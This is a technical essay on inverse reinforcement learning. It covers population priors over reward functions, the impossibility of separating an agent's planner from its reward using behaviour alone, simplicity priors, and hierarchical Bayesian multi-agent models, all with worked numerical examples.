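# Learned Population Priors over Reward Functions, and Whether They Separate What Agents Want from How They Plan

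## Inferring rewards from the behaviour of many agents

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from a record of what it does. The usual output is a reward function, which scores states or actions by how much the agent wants them. One agent's record is often short, so researchers also use other agents' records. An observer who has watched many agents can learn how rewards vary between them and use that distribution, called a population prior, as a starting belief about a new agent.

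Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that economists have long worked on the same problem, which they call preference elicitation. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the machine-learning version to Stuart Russell in 1998 and an engineering version, called inverse optimal control, to Rudolf Kalman in 1964. They list robotics, route-finding in Google Maps and self-driving vehicles in heavy traffic among the uses since then.

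How accurate the inferred reward has to be depends on its use. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes imitation from preference elicitation. A wrong reward is good enough for imitation if it correctly predicts the agent's behaviour, but not for preference elicitation, where somebody means to act on the reward as an account of what the person wants, perhaps in situations the person has never faced.

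### Rewards, policies and planners

The standard formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state *s* and picks an action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an online shop, where the state covers the customer's features and the contents of the cart, the action is the next product the shop suggests, and the reward is the profit at checkout.

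The reward function *R* assigns a number to each state or action. Later rewards are usually discounted, so a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The sum of the discounted rewards along a path is the return. A policy π gives the agent's action in each state, or a probability for each possible action. An observer can estimate the policy from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the agent's states and actions.

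In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the function that turns a reward function *R* into a policy π the planner, *p*, and write *p*(*R*) = π. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and failings, including how far ahead it looks, how much it discounts the future, what it forgets, and how often it takes an action it didn't intend. A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy are a decomposition of that policy. The observer wants to know *R* but sees only π, not *R* or *p*.

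### From reward to behaviour and back

An IRL method therefore has to assume something about the planner. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the agent behaves optimally, and characterises the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. But people make mistakes, and under this assumption a single mistake can rule out the true reward. Much of the later work instead assumes noisy rationality, in which the agent is more likely to take better actions but sometimes takes worse ones.

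The usual form is the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality. Let *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) be the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally from then on. Then

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(c\,Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(c\,Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

The number *c* is the inverse temperature (papers also write β, η or α), and it measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. When choosing between two actions whose values differ by 1, the agent picks the better one 50% of the time at *c* = 0, 73% at *c* = 1 and 95% at *c* = 3, approaching 100% as *c* grows. The choice probabilities depend only on differences between values, so adding the same amount to every option's value doesn't change them. Because *c* always multiplies *Q*\*, doubling the rewards and halving *c* also leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged.

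Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the noise on whole paths instead of single actions:

$$p(\tau) = \frac{q(\tau)\,\exp\big(R(\tau)\big)}{Z}$$

Here τ is a trajectory, a complete path of states and actions, *R*(τ) is its return, and *Z* is the sum of the numerator over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor *q*(τ), which *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes out, is the probability of the environment's state transitions along the path. If every action has only one possible outcome, *q*(τ) can be omitted and *p*(τ) is proportional to exp(*R*(τ)). A trajectory with a return of 3 is then about 2.7 times as likely as one with a return of 2. The formula has no *c* because the size of the rewards has the same effect.

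The method is named after the principle behind its formula, which is to pick the most random of all the distributions over paths that match the demonstrations' average features (such as minutes on motorways or the number of left turns). *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes how to fit the weights when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The algorithm raises a feature's weight when the demonstrations contain more of that feature than the current weights predict, lowers it when they contain less, and stops when the predictions match the demonstrations.

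Both rules give the probability of a demonstration for a given reward. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the softmax version round with Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$$

*D* is the set of demonstrations. The likelihood *P*(*D* | *R*) is the product of the softmax probabilities of all the actions in *D*, and *P*(*R*) is the prior. Combining the two gives the posterior, a distribution over reward functions, whereas earlier methods returned a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir offered several priors. A modeller who knows nothing about the rewards can use a uniform prior. If most states probably have negligible reward, a bell-shaped or sharply peaked prior around zero is better. For a task with a few goal states, they suggest a prior with peaks at both ends of the range. For adventure games, they built a prior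 in which the rewards of neighbouring states depend on each other, since it hardly matters whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure.

All of these priors come from the modeller's knowledge of the task. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) also put a prior on the inverse temperature, so the demonstrations inform the estimates of both the agent's reliability and its reward. Their sampling algorithms still assume that the noise has a softmax form.

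### Few demonstrations, many rewards

Ramachandran and Amir wanted a distribution over reward functions because one agent's behaviour is rarely enough to identify one reward function. In their four-state example, the agent's preferred action in state *s*₁ leads back to *s*₁ with probability 0.4 and to *s*₂ or *s*₃ with probability 0.3 each, and the agent keeps returning to *s*₁. A high reward at *s*₁ would explain this behaviour, but so would a high reward at *s*₂ or *s*₃, since *s*₁ leads to both.

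Bajgar and colleagues separate two sources of this uncertainty. Some rewards fit the behaviour equally well however long the observer watches, and the observer usually has only a limited set of demonstrations.

A population prior is plainly useful against the shortage of demonstrations. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues make the general point that a prior keeps a few data points from steering an estimate away from the truth, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose the unknown is how much a person values some health benefit. Across a group that the observer already knows, the values average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. A newcomer's handful of choices, taken alone, suggest 9, with a standard error of 2. If both distributions are normal, the best combined estimate weights each source by the inverse of its variance:

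$$\frac{5/1^2 + 9/2^2}{1/1^2 + 1/2^2} = \frac{7.25}{1.25} = 5.8$$

The estimate moves most of the way from 9 to the group mean, which statisticians call shrinkage. If further choices still give an estimate of 9 but cut the standard error to 0.5, the same formula gives 8.2. It also gives 8.2 if the standard error stays at 2 but the standard deviation across people is 4, because a newcomer at 9 is no longer unusual in such a varied group.

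Over many newcomers from the original group, shrinkage cuts the mean squared error from 4 to 0.8. But for the rare newcomer whose true value is 9, it raises the expected squared error from 4 to about 10.4. A population prior therefore improves the estimates for most people but makes them worse for unusual people.

Hierarchical Bayesian models estimate the 5 and the 1 from the other agents' demonstrations, together with each individual's reward. They start from a hyperprior, which is the modeller's belief about the population before any data. When Ghavamzadeh and colleagues surveyed the field in 2015, most IRL work still assumed a single expert with one fixed reward.

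### Three kinds of ambiguity

Shrinkage deals with noise, but some rewards fit equally well even with unlimited data, for different reasons. One is rescaling, which is harmless. Amin and Singh show that multiplying all of an agent's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves its optimal behaviour the same in every environment, so rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same wants. Another ambiguity arises when one environment offers too few choices. A single maze, for example, may have no fork at which two candidate rewards would lead to different turns. Amin and Singh resolve this by watching the agent in more environments. If the experimenter can set the dynamics freely, a small number of well-chosen environments is enough to recover the reward up to rescaling, provided it is not constant (a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal,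 so it can never be excluded). Armstrong and Mindermann identify a third ambiguity, between planner and reward, which is harder to resolve because Amin and Singh's remedy assumes that the agent acts optimally. If the planner is also unknown, one policy can be decomposed into many planner–reward pairs whose rewards can conflict. More environments may not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward.

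Even rescaling needs some care when there are many agents, because a group average means little if one person's rewards are in dollars and another's are in cents.

### A snack now or a health benefit later

Suppose a person can have a snack now, worth 3 to her, or a health benefit one step later, and she takes the snack. She may value the benefit at 10 but discount by a factor of 0.2 per step, so that it counts for 0.2 × 10 = 2 when she chooses. Or she may not discount at all and value the benefit at only 2. In both cases she compares 3 with 2. Adding softmax noise does not separate the two explanations. At *c* = 1, both predict that she takes the snack 73% of the time, so observing the choice a thousand times would not change the odds between them.

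Suppose a helper stocks her kitchen and can steer her towards either option. Steering her towards health gains 7 if the impatient reading is right and the helper counts the benefit at its full 10, but loses 1 if the patient reading is right. It is therefore worthwhile on average whenever the impatient reading has a probability above 1/8. The helper has to get that probability from the prior, because her choices don't change it.

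Counting the benefit at its full 10 is an assumption. Someone could argue that steep discounting is part of what she wants, in which case the snack is right for her on both readings. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative. It concerns what counts as wanting and what counts as erring, and it cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

Skalse and Abate treat discounting as part of the model that leads from reward to behaviour, which places it in the planner. They also cite extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward *t* steps away a weight of 1/(1 + *kt*). Suppose *k* = 1, and buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that is 30. At purchase, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so a person who plans to exercise buys the membership. One step later, exercising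 is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so if she did not foresee this change, she buys the membership but doesn't exercise. An observer might attribute the unused membership to a planning failure, but her reward function could also simply value owning a membership.

Learning how she discounts would not be enough. Suppose the observer knows that her discount factor is 0.2 and her *c* is 1, but not what the snack is worth. Her choice frequencies fix only the difference between the two discounted values, which is 1. A snack worth 3 and a benefit worth 10 produce that difference, and so do a snack worth 1 and a benefit worth 0. A patient chooser would take the benefit in the first case and the snack in the second. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. In nearly every environment where episodes must end, if the observed agent's discounting over the first step differs from the discounting the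 observer wants to plan with, some other reward fits the behaviour equally well but has a different optimal policy.

A new experiment that offers her the benefit with no delay would distinguish the impatient reading from the patient one. On the impatient reading, she now compares 10 with 3 and usually takes the benefit. On the patient reading, she compares 2 with 3 and usually keeps to the snack. But she might instead be patient, with the benefit worth 2 to her, and overrate it fivefold whenever it is immediately available. This account matches the impatient reading in both experiments, yet a helper who believed it would leave the snack alone. The new experiment therefore shows what the benefit is worth to her only if the observer has already ruled out planners of this kind.

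Suppose the observer has watched ten thousand other people before meeting her. If most of them discount steeply, it is more likely that she took the snack out of impatience, and a population prior can quantify how much more likely. But each of those people also took the snack for one of the same two reasons, so the observer can't count the steep discounters without already having told the reasons apart. This raises the question of whether population data can determine which pair of planner and reward is right, or whether the answer comes from the modeller's assumptions.

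## Why behaviour alone does not fix the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows what a person does in every possible state and how the environment responds to every action. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because the observer can already predict them all. The observer must still split the policy into a planner and a reward function. A one-line proof shows that behaviour puts no limit on the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't limit it. This second argument is more surprising, and part of it is a conjecture.

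### Every reward fits every policy

By Theorem 1 of the paper, for any policy π and any reward function *R* there is a planner *p* with *p*(*R*) = π. One such planner returns π for every reward function, which proves the theorem. Conversely, any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function, by the definition of "can produce". Behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only the planners that could never produce π.

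The same gap appears in Bayes' rule. The likelihood of a policy given a reward is a sum over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

The left-hand side is undefined without *P*(*p*), a belief about planners. A method that assumes softmax noise puts all of *P*(*p*) on one planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that what ought to be can't be deduced from what is.

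No observation changes the odds between two decompositions of the same policy, as with the patient and impatient readings of the snack choice. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, calls such pairs "prediction-identical" and compares them to two physical theories that make all the same predictions.

### Three degenerate pairs

Suppose a person eats one snack at work and one at home each day, and her choice doesn't affect where she goes next. She eats fruit at work and crisps at home. A sensible reading might be that she wants fruit in both places but lapses at home, when she is tired. On that reading, her reward is 1 for fruit and 0 for crisps, and her planner picks the better snack at work and the worse one at home.

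Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other planner-reward pairs that produce any given policy π. The indifferent planner returns π for every reward, so it can be paired with a reward of zero everywhere. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward and is paired with *R*<sub>π</sub>, which gives 1 to the action π takes in each state and 0 to every other action. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward and is paired with −*R*<sub>π</sub>.

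| | Wants fruit, lapses at home | Indifferent planner | Greedy planner | Anti-greedy planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit at work | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Crisps at work | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fruit at home | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crisps at home | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| What a helper maximising this reward provides (work, home) | fruit, fruit | anything | fruit, crisps | crisps, fruit |

All three planners reproduce her behaviour. The greedy planner picks the option with the higher reward, which is fruit at work and crisps at home, each with a reward of 1 against 0 for the alternative. The anti-greedy planner picks the option with the lower reward, and fruit at work and crisps at home each have a reward of −1. The indifferent planner returns fruit at work and crisps at home without using the rewards. On the first account she wants to do exactly what she does, on the second she hates everything she does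 and always picks the worst option, and on the third she wants nothing.

Nobody would believe any of these about a real person, but reversing the signs in the sensible pair gives an account that is harder to dismiss. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats each reward as *p* would treat its negative. Then −*p* applied to −*R* gives *p*(*R*), which is π again. In the example, −*R* gives −1 to fruit and 0 to crisps, and the reversed planner picks the lower-scoring snack at work and the higher-scoring one at home. On this account, she prefers crisps but lapses at work, perhaps because her colleagues are watching. A helper who believes this provides crisps at both places.

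### The cost of a wrong guess

Regret is the return that a policy loses compared with the best policy for the true reward. If she really wants fruit, the helper who provides crisps twice gets her 0 instead of 2, a regret of 2. A cautious helper could provide fruit once and crisps once. The regret is then 1 if she wants fruit and 1 if she wants crisps (she gets −1 instead of 0). No policy has a lower worst-case regret across these two rewards.

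The general proof uses the same pairing of a reward with its negative. Let *M* and *m* be the best and worst returns available under *R*, and let *V* be the return of the helper's policy. The policy's regret under *R* is *M* − *V*. Under −*R* the best available return is −*m* and the policy gets −*V*, so its regret is *V* − *m*. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m* whatever the policy is, so at least one of them is half of *M* − *m* or more. And *M* − *m* is the most that any policy could lose under *R*. Choosing the *R* with the widest gap gives

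$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

so every policy the helper could follow has a worst-case regret at least half as large as the largest regret possible.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved the bound in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for a robot whose reward sensor can be wrong in arbitrary ways. If the robot gets its highest readings by standing in the shower, either the shower has short-circuited the sensor or the shower really is the best place to be and the readings elsewhere are wrong. Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising, since a sensor that can fail in any way has no connection with the truth. Likewise, if a planner can fail in any way, behaviour has no connection with the reward. In reviews published online by NeurIPS (2018), a machine-learning conference, one reviewer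 of an earlier draft by Armstrong and Mindermann saw little new in extending the theorem to planners and advised them to emphasise simplicity instead.

This bound covers only the worst case. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar bound for an observer with an arbitrarily long record of someone's past. If two possible worlds would produce the same record but require different actions, any procedure that uses only the record errs at least half the time in one of them. The paper adds that learning personal preferences may still be possible, because the bound applies only when both worlds are candidates. Something other than the record has to rule one out, and a general preference for simple explanations is an obvious option.

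### Adding Occam's razor

The conclusions of such theorems usually no longer follow once simple hypotheses get more weight than complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. A million nines in a row has low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a million random digits has high complexity because the program has to contain the digits. A standard simplicity prior halves an object's probability for each extra bit in its shortest program.

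The length of the shortest program for a planner-reward pair depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes all complexities by at most some constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Occam's razor would then select the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a condition that excludes such rigged languages.

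They consider four operations on a planner–reward pair. Three of them run the planner on the reward to get π, then repackage π as the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy pair. The fourth reverses both signs. Each needs little code (the greedy planner, for instance, is a loop over the actions that remembers the best one so far). Write *K*<sub>L</sub>(*p*, *R*) for the complexity of a pair in language *L*, and *F*<sub>i</sub> for the operations. The language is *c*-reasonable if

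$$\max_{(p,R),\,i}\ \big[K_L(F_i(p,R)) - K_L(p,R)\big] \le c$$

which means that none of the operations ever adds more than *c* bits.

To see why Proposition 7 holds, suppose the simplest pair compatible with π takes 10,000 bits and *c* is 50. Running that pair and repackaging the result as any of the three degenerate pairs takes at most 10,050 bits, so all three are within 50 bits of the minimum. For Proposition 8, reversing both signs in a compatible pair adds at most 50 bits. Reversing them again restores the original, so the first reversal can't remove more than 50 bits either. A reward and its negative are therefore about equally complex once each has its matching planner.

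Both propositions follow almost directly from the definition of a *c*-reasonable language, so the argument depends on ordinary languages having a small *c*. That seems right, given how short the code is. But although 50 bits is small compared with 10,000, a pair that is 50 bits longer is about 10<sup>15</sup> times less probable under a prior that halves with every bit. Proposition 8 shows only that a simplicity prior can favour wanting fruit over wanting crisps, or the reverse, by at most *c* bits. It doesn't show that the two are equally probable, or that the shorter pair is the sensible one. The same NeurIPS reviewer raised a related problem with the earlier draft, where the degenerate pairs counted as simple only within a set whose size grew exponentially with a constant, and the draft gave no upper bound for that constant.

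### What is proved and what is conjectured

Propositions 7 and 8 could both be true even if the sensible pair is the simplest one. The shortest way to describe everything a person does might be to describe what she wants and how she fails, then combine the two. Each degenerate pair would then be the sensible pair with something added, which would make its description slightly longer, and Occam's razor would favour the sensible pair.

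To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann need Conjecture 9, which is that the complexity of a sensible pair is not close to the minimum. They call the conjecture informal and give three arguments of varying strength for it.

A sensible pair of planner and reward contains a great deal of information about bias. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to include the size of that effect for every product and every person. But the policy also includes what each person would pay after seeing each number, so the pair is more complex than the policy only if it contains information that the policy doesn't.

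The extra part may be information about how far each of her actions falls short of the best one. This shortfall can be computed from a sensible pair and is a complicated function of the state. In the degenerate pairs it is zero everywhere for the indifferent and greedy planners and constant for the anti-greedy one. If no short program can work out the complicated shortfalls from the policy, the sensible pair needs extra bits to encode them. The conjecture largely depends on there being no such program. The earlier draft assumed a formal version of this, which the NeurIPS reviewer called strong and unjustified. After reading the response to the review, the reviewer found the explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. The later text states the claim as a conjecture.

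Part of the evidence that no short program exists is that people disagree about what is rational. American and Indian respondents explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles where common answers conflict with expected utility theory, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one decomposition therefore takes information about who is judging and when. If 1,000 decompositions were acceptable to somebody, singling out one would take about 10 bits, but a helper doesn't need a particular one. The disagreement therefore supports the conjecture less than it may seem to, because it is little evidence about the complexity of the simplest acceptable decomposition.

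The remaining argument is that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple route from behaviour to wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call this indicative, not a proof. Physics took a long time too. It also allows degenerate pairs, such as an empty starting state with "laws" that list every event in history, and few physicists would give up on simplicity because of them. But physicists have good reason to think that the world follows compact laws, and it is much less clear that a brain contains one compact reward and a separate planner. If it doesn't, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may not divide into wants and failings.

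The conjecture is therefore plausible but far from established. It also can't be proved as it stands, because "reasonable" means only "compatible with human judgements about rationality". Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and add that a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem, since an algorithm could then search for the pair that best satisfies it. Anyone who wants to rely on simplicity has the same problem, because they would have to show that the simplest pair is reasonable.

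### Other measures of simplicity, and the whole-policy assumption

Counting running time as well as program length does little to rule out the indifferent and greedy pairs, as Armstrong and Mindermann explain in an appendix. The indifferent pair runs π once and never evaluates the reward, so it takes barely more time than π. The greedy pair looks slower, since checking *R*<sub>π</sub> for every action means running π once per action. But it can be almost as fast if the planner receives the reward's source code, because the planner can then recognise the wrapper around π and run π directly. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner doesn't help either, since the indifferent pair has a reward of zero and the greedy and anti-greedy planners are about as simple as planners get. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but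 not a hybrid that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others.

The result is stronger because it assumes the observer knows the whole policy. A real observer has a finite record and must also guess what the person would do in other situations. Simplicity can help with that guess, but completing the policy only gives the observer what the paper already assumes. People's statements about what they want do not fix the reward either, because they are also behaviour. When she says "I wish I ate less of this" at home, that is part of π, and the indifferent planner produces it just as it produces her eating the crisps. A listener who takes it as a report of her reward has already assumed something about her planner. But knowing the policy does not reveal what happens inside her head, and two people with identical policies could be running different algorithms.

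### Replies and refinements

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) accepts that simplicity fails and proposes starting instead from resource rationality, the idea that apparent mistakes often come from sensible use of limited time and computing power. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning. The paper suggests that a prior built on this idea "may avoid" the problem. Such a prior does count against two of the degenerate pairs, since an agent with no wants has no reason to spend effort on elaborate behaviour, and an agent that works out the best action in order to avoid it is wasting its effort. But it doesn't count against the greedy pair, whose planner needs little computation and never makes a mistake. Excluding that pair also requires a restriction on rewards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the same difficulty. For example, someone who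 buys ten apples and then two oranges might like apples more, or might have a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases. They propose treating utility functions that are too hard to compute as less plausible, but *R*<sub>π</sub> is no harder to compute than the behaviour itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann had also considered resource rationality. They thought the idea would be extremely difficult to carry out, and objected that it assumes people's goals are roughly evolution's goals. That objection applies to versions that treat biases as optimal for the environment humans evolved in, but it has less force against a prior that only penalizes computation. Either way, resource rationality is an assumption about what counts as an error, so the proposal is consistent with the theorem.

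Most recent theory avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the impossibility results as applying to a learner that infers planner and reward together with a bias towards joint simplicity. They themselves assume a standard planner and work out exactly which rewards remain possible under it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the answer for an agent with a known softmax-type planner, a known discount factor γ and a known environment. For any function Φ of the state, the reward

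$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

produces the same behaviour as *R*, where *s*′ is the next state. This is much milder than the ambiguity between planner and reward. *R* and *R*′ have the same optimal policy in that environment, so a helper who acts there with the same discount factor loses nothing by confusing them. A helper who confuses *R* with −*R* can lose everything.

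Other work allows the assumed planner to be somewhat wrong. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the agent behaves like a softmax chooser for some reward close to the true one. A wrong inverse temperature then only rescales the estimate, but other departures from softmax choice add a bias that no number of demonstrations removes. The size of the bias depends on how close the two rewards are, which the modeller has to specify. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) handles arbitrary mistakes, but it needs training data from agents that make the same kinds of mistake.

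*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) drops the model of the planner and requires only that the modeller set a limit on how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible return. In the snack example, suppose the limit is a loss of 1 per day. The anti-greedy reward fails because it implies a loss of 2. Wanting fruit and wanting crisps both pass, each with a loss of exactly 1. The zero reward and *R*<sub>π</sub> imply no loss, so no limit can exclude them. If the modeller tightens the limit below 1, the sensible reward fails while the zero reward and *R*<sub>π</sub> still pass.

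## Hierarchical Bayesian models of many agents' rewards

A hierarchical Bayesian model treats the population prior as unknown and learns it together with each agent's reward. Psychologists use the same kind of model to explain how people learn which kinds of objects tend to produce which kinds of effects. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) presents priors as the result of inference at a higher level of such a model. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) applied hierarchical Bayesian modeling to IRL in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*.

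### Three levels

The hyperprior *P*(φ) is at the top, and covers the possible populations. In the middle is the population prior φ, which describes how rewards and policies vary across agents. At the bottom, each agent *m* has its own reward *R*<sub>m</sub> and policy π<sub>m</sub>, and the policy produces a demonstration *d*<sub>m</sub>:

$$\phi \sim P(\phi), \qquad (R_m, \pi_m) \sim \phi, \qquad d_m \sim \pi_m$$

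Applying Bayes' rule to the demonstrations updates the odds between candidate populations, and the updated odds then improve the estimate for each agent. Because φ covers rewards and policies jointly, it also fixes the planner, which is the way an agent's policy depends on its reward.

Empirical Bayes is a shortcut that picks the population that best fits the demonstrations and then treats it as known. Full hierarchical Bayes, which Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use, keeps a posterior over populations and averages across it. The difference matters most when there are few agents. Suppose we estimate from four people's choices that they value a health benefit at 3, 5, 5 and 7, each with a standard error of 2. These estimates have a variance of 2, which is less than the noise variance of 4. The best-fitting population therefore has a standard deviation of 0, and the empirical Bayes estimate is that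 all four people value the benefit at exactly 5.

A hierarchical observer might know that the mean is 5 (a simplification to keep the calculation short) and start with even odds between a standard deviation across people of 0 and one of 2. After seeing the four estimates, she gives 71% probability to 0 and 29% to 2, so she still allows that people differ. For the person at 7, her estimate is 5 if the standard deviation is 0 and 6 if it is 2, which gives a weighted average of 5.3.

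With thousands of agents, full hierarchical Bayes and empirical Bayes usually agree. But if two candidate populations predict the same demonstrations for every agent, their posterior odds equal their prior odds under the hyperprior. Gradient-based meta-learning, which fits a shared starting point to many tasks, is closer to empirical Bayes.

### Drawing the reward first

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf propose two models. In the one that can be called the softmax model, the population supplies each agent with a reward and, separately, an inverse temperature, and the two together determine the policy:

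$$R_m \sim \psi, \qquad c_m \sim \mathrm{Gamma}(g_1, g_2), \qquad \pi_m(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(c_m\,Q^*_{R_m}(s,a)\big)$$

Here ψ is the distribution of rewards across agents, and the gamma parameters *g*₁ and *g*₂ describe how reliability, *c*, varies from agent to agent. The observer learns all three. Because the gamma distribution covers only positive numbers, the prior excludes agents with negative *c* before any data arrive. In a one-step choice, such an agent would pick the worse option more often, like the reversed planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

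Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use a Dirichlet distribution for the rewards, which makes every reward non-negative and makes an agent's rewards over all states add up to 1. This rules out doubling the rewards and halving *c*, and they count it as an advantage that the reward is now clearly separated from *c*. But the separation is incomplete. Rewards of (1, 0) with *c* = 1 produce the same behaviour as rewards of (0.75, 0.25) with *c* = 2, because *c* times the difference between the two rewards is 1 in each case. This doesn't matter to a helper, since both sets of rewards describe the same wants, but an observer who wants to know how reliable the agent is has to fall back on the prior.

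The simplest sampling algorithm guesses whole populations and scores them:

1. Draw a candidate population from the hyperprior, consisting of a reward distribution and two gamma parameters.
2. For each agent, draw a reward and an inverse temperature from that population.
3. Compute each agent's softmax policy, and from it the probability of the actions in that agent's demonstration.
4. Multiply these probabilities across agents to get the candidate's score.
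5. After many candidates, divide each score by the total to get a weight. The estimate of an agent's reward is the weighted average of the rewards drawn for that agent.

Suppose candidate A's draws give two agents' demonstrations probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and candidate B's give 0.05 and 0.3. Multiplying each pair gives scores of 0.02 and 0.015, so A gets 57% of the weight. The same weight applies to the second agent, even though B's draw made that agent's demonstrations three times as probable. Using more candidates averages out these chance differences, but with many agents or long demonstrations, nearly every candidate scores close to zero, and a few with lucky draws get almost all the weight.

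The alternative is a Metropolis–Hastings sampler. In the single-agent version by Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, each step proposes a reward and an inverse temperature from the prior, computes the softmax policy, and compares how probable the demonstration is under the proposed and current pairs. The sampler always moves to the proposed pair if it makes the demonstration more probable, and moves one time in three if it makes the demonstration a third as probable. The distribution of pairs it visits over a long run approximates the posterior.

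### Starting from the policy

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf call a parametric form such as the softmax "awkward and hard to justify", and think it more natural to state a belief about how close to optimal the agent is. Their other model, the near-optimality model, therefore starts with a prior over policies. The demonstrations update this prior directly, and rewards play no part at this stage. A policy π is ε-optimal for a reward if, from every starting state, it loses less than ε compared with the best policy. The observer has a prior β over ε and a measure λ over rewards. For a given π and ε, she keeps only the rewards for which π is ε-optimal, a set written $\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon^\pi$, and spreads the probability over them in proportion to λ. The probability that the reward lies in some set *B* is then

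$$P(R \in B \mid D) = \int\!\!\int_0^\infty \frac{\lambda(B \cap \mathcal{R}_\varepsilon^\pi)}{\lambda(\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon^\pi)}\; d\beta(\varepsilon)\; dP(\pi \mid D)$$

With a finite list of candidate rewards, the algorithm samples policies from *P*(π | *D*), computes each policy's loss under each reward, and sorts the losses. The set of qualifying rewards doesn't change between two neighbouring losses, so those rewards share the probability β gives to that interval. The algorithm then averages over the sampled policies.

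The two models can draw opposite conclusions from the same behaviour. Suppose a person chooses between fruit and crisps every day, and the observer has seen enough choices to know that she takes fruit 73% of the time. Three rewards are equally likely beforehand: she likes only fruit and loses 0.27 a day by sometimes taking crisps, she likes only crisps and loses 0.73 a day by taking fruit, or she likes both equally and loses nothing. Let ε have an exponential prior with rate 1. With probability 24%, ε is below 0.27, and only indifference keeps her loss below ε. With probability 28%, ε is between 0.27 and 0.73, and indifference and liking only fruit each have probability one half. With probability 48%, ε is higher, and all three rewards have probability one third.

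| Reward (fruit, crisps) | Daily loss | Softmax model | Near-optimality model, rate 1 | Near-optimality model, rate 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.27 | 100% | 30% | 3% |
| (½, ½) | 0 | 0% | 54% | 97% |
| (0, 1) | 0.73 | 0% | 16% | under 0.1% |

Under the softmax model she certainly prefers fruit, because with a positive *c* only someone who prefers fruit takes it more than half the time. The near-optimality model depends only on how much she loses, and an indifferent person loses nothing whatever she does. Assuming more strongly that she is competent (rate 10) makes indifference even more likely. This indifference is a mild version of the zero reward that Armstrong and Mindermann pair with their indifferent planner.

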